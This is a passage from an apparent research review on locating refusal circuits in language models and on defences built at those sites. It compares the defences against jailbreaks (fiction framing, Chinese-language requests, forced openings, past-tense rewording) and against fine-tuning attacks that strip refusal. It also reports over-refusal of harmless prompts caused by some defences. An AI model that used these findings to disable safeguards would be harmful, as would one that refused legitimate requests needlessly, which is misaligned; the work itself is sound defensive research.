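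They applied it to the differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models. They compared it with expected gradients, which estimates integrated gradients by sampling random points on the path. Both methods found small groups of weights, 2% of the 1B model and 1% of the 8B model, that accounted for most refusals. The side effects of changing those weights were very different. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge.

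| Model | Weights chosen by | Mathematics | Instructions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | No change | 29.5% | 48.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Expected gradients | 10.5% | 35.1% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Learned scores | 28.5% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No change | 81.0% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Expected gradients | 76.5% | 47.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Learned scores | 79.5% | 71.7% | 69.5% |

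The gradient method found weights that refusal depends on, but it also wrongly included many that the models need for other things, especially following instructions. A test that measured only refusal would have shown the two methods broadly agreeing.

Arora and colleagues also compared rankings of attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a benchmark of tasks such as arithmetic and indirect object identification. The learned scores and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads fairly similarly and differed mainly on feed-forward blocks, the component type for which Nguyen and colleagues saw signs flip.

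Activation patching did worse than some gradient methods on this benchmark, which measures how much of a behaviour survives when only the top-ranked components keep their normal activations. The learned scores beat expected gradients by 0.76 points on average and beat patching single components away from the correct answer by 0.92. Patching towards the correct answer did about as badly as a random ranking. Exact measurements of single components can be a poor way to choose a group when the components depend on one another or have the same function. If a path-based gradient score and single-component patching disagree about refusal, a researcher who wants a group of sites should test the groups chosen by both methods before concluding that the gradient score is wrong.

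## Defences placed at a located site

A developer who has located sites linked to refusal can retrain, rescale, skip or monitor them. Defences of each kind have blocked some known attacks. But training a model on refusals tends to make it refuse more wherever the training is applied, so blocking an attack doesn't show that the location mattered. To show that it did, the developer needs a matched control that applies the same intervention, of equal size, to sites the method did not select. Comparing the defence with ordinary training of the whole model also helps, since that training doesn't require locating anything.

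### Training only selected neurons

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, used a form of integrated gradients to choose which neurons to train. Their method, Targeted Neuron Tuning, starts from attack prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. For each prompt, they recorded the model's normal reply. They then raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a in ten steps and measured how far the model's predictions were from those in the normal run. If D is that distance, averaged over the reply, the score is, apart from its sign:

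$$I = a \int_0^1 D'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha = D(a) - D(0)$$

The size of I therefore equals the change in the output from removing the neuron. A single gradient at the normal activation would always be zero, which is the problem Syed and colleagues described with KL divergence.

This score measures a neuron's importance to the whole reply, not to refusal specifically. A neuron that the model needs for grammar could score as highly as one that detects harm. Shi and colleagues took the 100 or 200 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt, then selected those that ranked this high on more than 5% of the prompts for a given attack. Wei and colleagues had excluded weights that also matter on ordinary prompts, but Shi and colleagues didn't exclude such neurons. They then trained only the output weights of the selected neurons, on 100 attack prompts paired with refusals.

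The four attacks hid the request in nested fiction, buried it in a distracting task, put it in Chinese, or dictated the opening of the reply. Shi and colleagues compared their method with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices added to them. Both methods trained the same number of weights. The table shows the average percentage of safe replies at the largest size they tested for each model.

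| Model | Original, all four attacks | LoRA, all four | Selected neurons, all four | Original, without Chinese | LoRA, without Chinese | Selected neurons, without Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.3 | 69.9 | 97.9 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.6 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.2 | 71.8 | 91.5 | 36.9 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 92.1 | 99.5 | 62.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

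Replies to the requests in Chinese counted as safe only if they were also in Chinese. The Llama models with LoRA often replied in English, and those replies scored zero whatever they contained. When the Chinese-language attack is excluded, LoRA did as well as the selected neurons in both Llama models, but the selected neurons still did much better in the two smaller models.

The two methods differed in more than location. The number of trained weights is consistent with LoRA on the query and value matrices of every attention layer, whereas the selected neurons are all in feed-forward layers. Both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a higher one than direct training. A cleaner test would compare a LoRA adapter placed only in the layers where the selected neurons cluster (the middle ones, in Gemma-2B) with the same adapter placed in other layers. Shi and colleagues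 did not run this test.

In a control experiment, training three random sets of neurons of equal size left each model about as vulnerable as before, or more so. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2B with a general safety dataset, training the selected neurons raised the share of safe replies from 68.9% to 100%, while training random ones resulted in between 42.5% and 81.9%.

Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons are barely active on any given prompt. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its activation times its output weights, so the same change in those weights has ten times the effect if the neuron is ten times as active. The method selects neurons with a large effect on the output, so training them would probably change the model more than training random neurons, even if they had no special link to attacks. Neurons that score equally highly on ordinary prompts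 would make a better control.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained 136 neurons that the method had selected for all three attacks, and separately 136 of the 1,399 that it had selected for only one attack. After training on the shared neurons, Gemma-2B gave 93% to 100% safe replies, depending on the attack. After training on the others, it gave 65% to 84%, not far from the original model's 59% to 76%. The researchers conclude that some neurons interfere with safety training, but the shared neurons may just be the ones with the largest effect on any reply.

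The protection carried over to some unseen attacks. After training on three attacks, the four models gave 88% to 92% safe replies to the held-out distraction attack, up from between 6% and 72%. Training on a single attack was less reliable. When Gemma-2B trained only on prompts that dictate the opening of the reply, its safe replies to Chinese requests fell from 76% to 40%, although some of the replies not counted as safe may have been refusals in English.

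Shi and colleagues also tried automatically optimised prompts built from new harmful requests. Llama-3-8B replied safely 97% to 98% of the time with selected neurons and 93.5% to 98.5% of the time with LoRA. They report no figures for the original model on these prompts, and none for random neurons on any unseen attack.

The side effects were mostly small. On 100 harmless questions, refusals fell from 15% to 7.5% in the Qwen model, rose from 0% to 8.25% in Llama-3-8B and changed by no more than one point in the other two models. Average scores on five general benchmarks fell by at most 2.7 points, but Llama-3-8B lost 5 to 8 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

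### Rescaling attention heads

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) addresses a narrower weakness, which is that models that refuse a harmful request often answer it when it is in the past tense. The researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find the attention heads involved. They built one set of circuits from requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another from requests that it refused in both. They kept only the heads that appeared in the first set but not the second, which left 7 to 11 heads in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

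Setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads. For a finer adjustment, Park and colleagues learned a multiplier for every number in a head's output. If h is that output and s is the list of multipliers, the model uses

$$h' = s \odot h$$

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. They trained s on past-tense requests paired with refusals and kept everything else fixed. For the 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to only 1,408 trained numbers.

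The final step fine-tuned the model's own weights on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed the multipliers. This was meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads. The finished defence isn't confined to the located heads, because the fine-tuning could change weights anywhere in the model.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless prompts are from OR-Bench Hard, a benchmark of acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones.

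| Method | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% of examples are refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% of examples are refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Multipliers only, random heads | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4% |
| Multipliers only, located heads | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Full method, random heads | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2% |
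| Full method, located heads | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The method more than doubled unnecessary refusals, although Park and colleagues describe it as keeping them low. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 12.9% to 70.5%, while attack success fell from 51% to 8%. In Gemma-2-9B, attack success fell to 19% and the model refused 88.0% of the harmless prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, attack success fell to 9% and the model refused 69.2% of them. MMLU scores barely changed in any of the four models.

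With random heads instead of the located ones, the full method blocked slightly more attacks but refused far more harmless prompts. This is some evidence that the location matters, but it comes from one random set in one model, and the two versions balanced blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts differently. Linear interpolation between the two ordinary fine-tuning results gives a rough estimate of what the extra steps gained. At an attack success rate of 8%, ordinary fine-tuning would refuse about 72% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66.8% for the full method. That gain of about five percentage points is modest, and the training and test prompts came from the same 100 harmful requests.

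The tests on unseen attacks raise more doubt about the location. In the Llama model trained against past-tense requests, the success rate of two other attacks also fell, from 15% to 1% for automatically optimised prompts and from 30% to 15% for requests in logical notation. Repeating the full procedure separately for each attack identified only four heads for the first and two for the second. Just one of these was on the past-tense list, yet the success rates were almost the same, at 1% and 13%. If almost entirely different heads give the same protection, that protection probably comes mostly from the general training on refusals. Running the random-head version on these two attacks would help to settle this.

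### Editing weights inside a circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, changed only weights inside the located circuit. They wanted models to refuse more requests in one chosen category (crime, hate, health advice, legal advice or sexual content) without refusing harmless ones.

They used EAP-IG with a score that compares the model's first-token predictions to its average predictions for refusals and for compliant replies. They averaged the absolute scores over many contrast pairs and selected the top fraction of feed-forward channels in every layer, usually less than 5% of the model's weights. As with SNIP, the selection can include channels that work against refusal. Because every layer contributes the same fraction, the method can't show which layers matter.

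The researchers then trained two copies of the model on harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected weights. They subtracted one set of weights from the other and added a multiple of the difference to the original model:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the weights of the refusing and complying copies, and α sets the strength of the edit. Whatever both copies learned equally, such as the style of the training prompts, cancels out.

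Kasliwal and colleagues compared this with weight steering, which makes the same kind of edit without restricting it to a circuit. Averaged over six models and five categories, the original models refused 23% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Unrestricted editing raised these figures to 64% and 14%, and restricted editing raised them to 62% and 4%. The restriction made the edit more selective, but editing only 5% of the weights might have fewer side effects wherever those weights are, so the researchers also edited the channels with the lowest scores.

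| Model | Category | Highest-scoring: harmful refused | Highest-scoring: harmless refused | Lowest-scoring: harmful refused | Lowest-scoring: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Crime | 88.2% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hate | 86.4% | 1.0% | 89.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Health | 47.2% | 1.0% | 82.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 24.4% | 2.8% | 82.0% | 37.6% |
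| Gemma-3-4B | Sexual | 93.8% | 4.6% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Crime | 80.4% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hate | 79.2% | 1.0% | 59.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Health | 34.4% | 3.4% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Legal | 27.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sexual | 52.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the low-scoring weights in Llama lack the signals that cause refusal. That fits three of the five categories, but editing those weights raised refusals to 91.2% for crime and from 44.2% to 59.0% for hate. In Gemma, editing the low-scoring channels produced more refusals of harmful prompts in four of the five categories, but usually many more unnecessary refusals too. For hate, the two edits did about equally well. Refusal training can therefore work through the channels with the lowest gradient scores, and in Gemma, using the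 gradient score to choose channels mostly makes refusals more selective.

A more informative comparison would use edit strengths that give the same rate of harmful refusals and include random channels. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Gemma kept most of its general ability, with its MMLU score falling by at most 0.9 points. Llama's score fell by 6.0 points after the edit for crime and by at most 2.2 after the others. There are no matching figures for the unrestricted edit.

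On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, refusals rose from 63% to 66–86% in Gemma and from 68% to 70–83% in Llama. Edits for one category also affected others. In Gemma, the edit for crime raised refusals of legal questions from 20% to 80%, although that part of the benchmark is small. If each category had its own circuit, an edit for one should have had much less effect on the others. Kasliwal and colleagues did not report a test on attack prompts, so the edits may not protect against them.

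### Skipping layers

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), Kadali and Papalexakis used probes instead of gradients to choose which layers to skip. For each layer, they reduced the activations to 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier on those numbers to separate attack prompts from ordinary ones. When a new prompt arrives, the method skips every layer whose classifier gives a probability of attack above 0.7.

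The method was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its refusal behaviour, so that existing safeguards couldn't account for the result. It blocked 78 of 100 attack prompts and preserved normal replies to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts. Skipping only the attention part of the layers blocked 61 attacks and preserved 92 normal replies.

Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent replies to attack prompts as blocks, as well as refusals, so skipping layers may just have broken the model on those prompts. The classifiers also decide when to skip layers, so ordinary prompts may be unaffected mainly because they rarely trigger the method. Skipping random layers after the same trigger might block just as many attacks, but they did not test this. They also don't report how many of the 100 attacks worked before the intervention. They caution that a layer that separates attack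 prompts from ordinary ones well doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour.

The training and test attack prompts trace back to the same public collection, and most ask the model to play a role or ignore its rules. The researchers left automatically optimised attacks for later work.

### Gradients as a warning signal

Gradients can also serve as a detector, without any change to the model. The best-known example is GradSafe, from 2024, which pairs each prompt with the compliant opening "Sure". It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely, then compares this gradient with the average gradient for known harmful prompts:

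$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to "Sure" after prompt x. The vector g_unsafe is the average gradient for the harmful prompts, and θ_S is the part of the weights where the gradients for harmful and harmless prompts differ most. A high score S means that the prompt's gradient on those weights points in a similar direction to g_unsafe. Computing the score requires one backward pass and no generated text.

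In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe on attacks that spread a request over several turns. They scored the user's turns one at a time, in overlapping groups, or all together, and gave each conversation its highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations by human writers and 149 successful ones by an automated attacker that works gradually towards its goal. For comparison, they used 183 harmless conversations written by another model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The table gives AUROC.

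| Attacks | Harmless conversations | Model | One turn | Three turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Synthetic | Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human | Real | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Automated | Real | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human | Real | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked nearly perfect against the synthetic conversations, but a threshold that flagged 8.7% of those flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of this gap comes from length. The synthetic conversations mostly had two turns, while the real ones matched the human attacks in length, and a conversation with more turns has more chances of a high maximum. Some of the real conversations also contained attack-like text, which Sheta and colleagues left in because a deployed detector would encounter it too.

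Even the best setting would be hard to use. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the real conversations, scoring one turn at a time caught 51% of the human attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

Adding context made detection worse in Llama, probably because harmless turns pull the gradient away from the reference direction. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, where using the whole conversation worked slightly better than anything else. The automated attacks scored below ordinary conversations when the researchers used three or more turns. In these attacks, the user's messages stay neutral and the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't see. The researchers built a reference direction and selected weights separately for Qwen, but didn't test whether other weights in either model would have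 worked better.

### Following refusal across layers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that detectors that use only the end of the prompt lose information. To find better positions, they used activation patching on 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as one about a bomb and one about a cake. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, three layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

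The effect of patching was strong at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the token just after it. It then faded and partly returned at the last token. In a larger test on Llama-3.2-3B, patching just after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs, against about 30% at the last token. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. They used patching only to cause refusals, not to prevent them, so the results don't show that the model needs these activations to refuse.

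SALO is a small detector network that takes the activations from a block of middle layers at every token position. It searches for local patterns across neighbouring layers and tokens and keeps the strongest match. Its developers trained it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts after filtering out attacks. They expected it to work on attacks anyway, because causal attention prevents a suffix from altering the activations at the request's tokens. This argument doesn't cover attacks that put text before the request or reword it.

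The table compares SALO with GradSafe and an ordinary linear probe. It shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each detector caught when its threshold flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Detector | No attack | Forced opening | Optimised suffix | Optimised natural-language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GradSafe | 99.4 | 0 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 |
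| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | GradSafe | 88.1 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GradSafe | 100.0 | 12.0 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

GradSafe did well on plain requests and badly on most attacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the attacks make "Sure" a natural way to begin a response, which removes the resistance to that opening that GradSafe measures. SALO's advantage over the probe is large in Mistral and much smaller in Qwen. The probe is a far simpler classifier, so SALO's extra capacity could account for part of its advantage.

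The evidence that token positions matter is stronger than the evidence that layers do. Averaging the matches over all positions in Llama, instead of keeping the strongest, reduced detection of the natural-language attack from 100% to 0%. The alternative blocks of layers tested all overlapped the original, and most results changed little. Without a test on early or late layers, it is unclear whether patching helped in choosing the layers. SALO also hasn't been tested on the kind of real conversations where GradSafe failed, despite GradSafe's AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on XSTest. SALO depends on the model recognising the harm, so it can miss a request written in a code that the model fails to interpret.

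In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) offer an explanation for why a signal of harm survives an attack. They compared attention heads in two Llama models on harmless prompts, on harmful requests that the models refused, and on successful attacks built from the same requests. Under attack, some early heads contributed less to the refusal direction, while some heads in the middle layers contributed more. Ablating these middle-layer heads considerably weakened the signal in the middle layers, which supports monitoring there. The sample is narrow, though, because the model refused the original request and answered the disguised one for only 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attack prompts.

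Attackers with access to a model's weights can use the same kinds of scores to choose which parts to disturb. Yin and colleagues found that interfering with a few of the early attention heads stopped most refusals. Those heads therefore influence refusal, but the model may also compute it elsewhere.

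## Whether such defences hold when the attack changes

The place where a model produces refusal may not be a good place to protect it, even when a developer has located it correctly, because an attacker may be able to stop refusal somewhere else. Two studies of other behaviours tested a related question, whether a located site is the best place to change a model. A 2026 study then tested a defence of refusal at a located site against attackers who knew about the defence.

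### Editing facts away from where tracing finds them

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers have used to decide which layers to edit. It takes a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle, and adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In that example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

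$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) calculated T for 652 facts that GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, states correctly. They also edited weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer, mostly with ROME, which changes one feed-forward weight matrix. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best on facts with a high T at the edited layer.

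T did not predict the success of the edit. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding T raised this to only 94.8%.

A ceiling effect could be part of the explanation, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left T little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and T never explained more than a further 3.2%. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. In their view, tracing shows where information is carried,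 but this doesn't settle where to intervene.

The layer still mattered a great deal, but tracing an individual fact didn't help to choose it. Refusal could behave differently, because a developer wants one set of sites that works for many harmful prompts, not a separate site for each. The models also had no safety training. For a defence, though, it may be more worrying that ROME worked at nearly every layer. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove refusal is also editing it, and could have just as many places to choose from.

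### Random heads that work as well as located ones

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an existing method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and selects the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. It then adds to each selected head's output a fixed vector based on the difference between that head's average activations on truthful and untruthful answers. Editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of the same size, many of which had no noticeable effect.

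That looks like a successful matched control, but the fixed vectors come from the same kind of activations as the probes. A head that separates the two kinds of answer badly also gets a noisy vector, so the comparison favours the located heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At one layer, the edit changes the residual stream r as follows:

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

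Here o lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer, H is the chosen set of heads, and W_h is the matrix that converts head h's output into an addition to the residual stream. Training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers sets the directions b_h and the weights a, which determine how strongly the edit acts on each token.

Wang and Veitch found that trained edits to the located heads worked about as well as training the attention output in every layer, their measure of aligning the full model. The random sets of heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the full model alone, none of which had high probe accuracy. The located heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

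Only the chosen heads write the edit, but a · o in the formula uses the outputs of every head in the layer, so an edit at one random head can use information from the other 31. The experiment therefore shows that many heads are good places to write the edit from, but it is weaker evidence that each of them carries the information the edit needs.

The study also chose its heads with probes, and it tested truthfulness on an older model with no attacker. For refusal, training the edits may not always remove the difference between located and random heads, since the trained multipliers in *ASGUARD* blocked more attacks at located heads than at random ones. Still, Wang and Veitch's result implies that developers running a matched control should train the random sites as carefully as the located ones.

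### The case for freezing safety layers

The most direct defence is to stop fine-tuning from changing the part of the model where refusal was located. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the original claim about "safety layers" in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, and describe these layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. According to *Surgery* (2026), they found seven safety layers among the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and nine among the 32 of Llama-2-7B.

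*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a defence called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which keeps the safety layers fixed while the rest of the model learns a new task. The version published in 2025 reports that SPPFT "can significantly preserve LLM security while maintaining performance" and takes less computing than full fine-tuning.

*Surgery* provides some independent support for the general region, finding that different methods largely agree on the importance of early and middle layers. However, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* failed to reproduce the exact boundaries. Developers also can't tell from broad agreement about location what happens when someone trains the remaining layers specifically to stop refusing.

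### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran that test on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from four families. The original models refused 91% to 100% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they refused at most 6%.

Before trying any defence, Lee and colleagues examined what the fine-tuning had damaged. A probe trained on each original model could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the fine-tuned version, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995. It beat a classifier based only on words in 67 of 72 tests. But the scores had shifted so far that the probe's accuracy at its old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of those 72 tests.

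The remaining separation is weak evidence that any safety training survived. On the same prompts, probes on three base models, which had never learned to refuse, reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes on their safety-trained versions. Most of the separation therefore comes from ordinary pretraining.

Activation patching gave a more specific answer. Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire residual stream with the original's, both for the prompt and for every new token of the reply. If R(ℓ) is the share of requests refused after patching layer ℓ, and L is the last layer, the recovery depth is:

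$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R(L)\}$$

Refusal returned suddenly as the patch moved up through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 brought refusals to at most 5%, while patching layer 15 brought them to between 77% and 91%. Refusal returned about halfway through four of the models, two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-14B and four-fifths of the way through Yi-1.5-9B. In every model, the average recovery depth was the same after 50 and 100 harmful examples. The main sweep measured only eight layers per model, so the depth may vary more than these figures show.

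Any large change to the residual stream might trigger a refusal, so the researchers also patched in activations from a harmless prompt. This led to refusals at most 10% of the time. In the middle layers, activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals. The original patch therefore worked partly because it carried information about harm in general and partly because it matched the request.

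Recovery at layer 15 means that the layers above it can still refuse if they receive the original model's activations, even though fine-tuning changed those layers too. The layers up to layer 15 therefore look like the ones to protect.

### Repeating the attack with those layers frozen

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the attack on the rest of the model. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end. They counted refusals by searching for standard phrases in fluent replies, and used Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, to identify unsafe replies. The table shows results after 100 harmful examples, with the range over three training runs.

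| Model | Layers frozen | Refused, located layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, control layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
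| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the located layers had no benefit when measured by refusals. Freezing the control layers did no worse, with 0% to 7% of requests refused. Freezing the located layers did make all six models less harmful by Llama Guard's ratings, while freezing the control layers had little effect on most of them.

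The two measures differ because many of the safe replies contained no standard refusal phrase. With nothing frozen, 7% of replies were safe but had no such phrase, and freezing the located layers raised this to 30%. About two-thirds of those replies included a legal or ethical warning. For example, one model replied "No, it's best to be respectful and kind" when asked to teach people how to harass others online. Liu and colleagues saw a similar shift from stock refusals to warnings when they ablated neurons in Qwen3-4B.

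The near-zero refusal figures overstate how dangerous the frozen models are. The models are still unsafe, with about half or more of the replies judged harmful in five of the six. The difference from the control is evidence that layer position matters, but the control is weak in the two models with the most frozen layers. In Yi-1.5-9B, the located and control sets share 32 of their 40 layers.

### Where the damage moved

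When the researchers repeated the patching on the Llama model attacked with 18 layers frozen, the recovery depth had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals.

Some movement in the recovery depth is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and attacked models. Patching them changes nothing, so any successful attack must leave a recovery depth above the frozen region. In the experiment, the recovery depth moved about ten layers in Llama and two to nine in the other models. When Lee and colleagues froze only the first six layers of Llama, well below layer 15, the recovery depth did not change.

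Patching in the opposite direction gave consistent results. Putting the attacked Llama model's late activations into the original model cut refusals from 93–95% to zero. Activations from a version fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 70–85%, so most of the effect came from the harmful training.

A simple model shows how a correct location can fail as a defence. Suppose that the lower layers produce a signal of harm, d, and the upper layers convert it into refusal with strength r:

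$$F = 6\,d\,r$$

Both d and r are 1 in the original model, so the refusal score is 6. An attack reduces d to 0 and leaves r at 1. Patching the original d back in restores the score to 6, which correctly identifies the lower layers as the damaged part. If the developer then freezes those layers, d stays at 1, but a new attack can still bring the score to 0 by reducing r to 0. Patching reveals only the step that a particular attack damaged, but a defence has to protect every step that refusal depends on. An attack could also strengthen a competing signal to comply without changing d or r, similar to what Guo and colleagues found in the late layers after harmless fine-tuning.

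More accurate gradient scores alone wouldn't solve this. Lee and colleagues chose the frozen layers by patching, which measures the change in replies directly instead of approximating it with gradients. Corrections such as AtP\* and the second-order term are meant to bring gradient scores closer to patching results. Even if the scores matched those results perfectly here, the same layers would be frozen, and the defence would fail in the same way.

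A defender can measure again after each attack and freeze the new site as well, but this soon leaves little of the model to train. When the researchers left only the last one or two layers trainable, the attack still cut refusals to 13% or less in four models. The two OLMo models refused more often, turning down 33% to 96% of requests. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused explicitly, but Llama Guard judged at most 3% of its replies unsafe. With four trainable layers at one end of the model, the attack worked in all six models, leaving refusals at 0% to 32% and unsafe replies at 50% to 95%.

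### Why the published evaluation looked better

Lee and colleagues also tested the four models for which Li and colleagues had published SPPFT layers, freezing exactly those layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models refused 0% to 19% of harmful requests, compared with at least 93% before. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers higher up, and the models refused 0% to 15%. Gemma-2B showed the clearest sign of a benefit, refusing 12–19% against 4–15% for the control, but the control did better in one of the three runs.

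Lee and colleagues trained directly on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, whereas they describe the original tests as using ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which teaches a model to respond in a special way to a trigger. The abstract of the 2024 version also mentions only "non-malicious backdoor data or normal data", while the 2025 abstract refers more broadly to fine-tuning attacks.

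Both sets of results can be right. Ordinary training weakens refusal as a side effect, and freezing the layers where this would happen may be enough to prevent it. But training on harmful examples rewards the model for overcoming refusal, so it keeps changing the unfrozen layers until the model complies. SPPFT may therefore help a company that fine-tunes its own model on ordinary data, but do little to stop a customer who wants to remove the safeguards.

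### Where freezing does help

The results with fewer harmful examples support that reading. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused after smaller attacks.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
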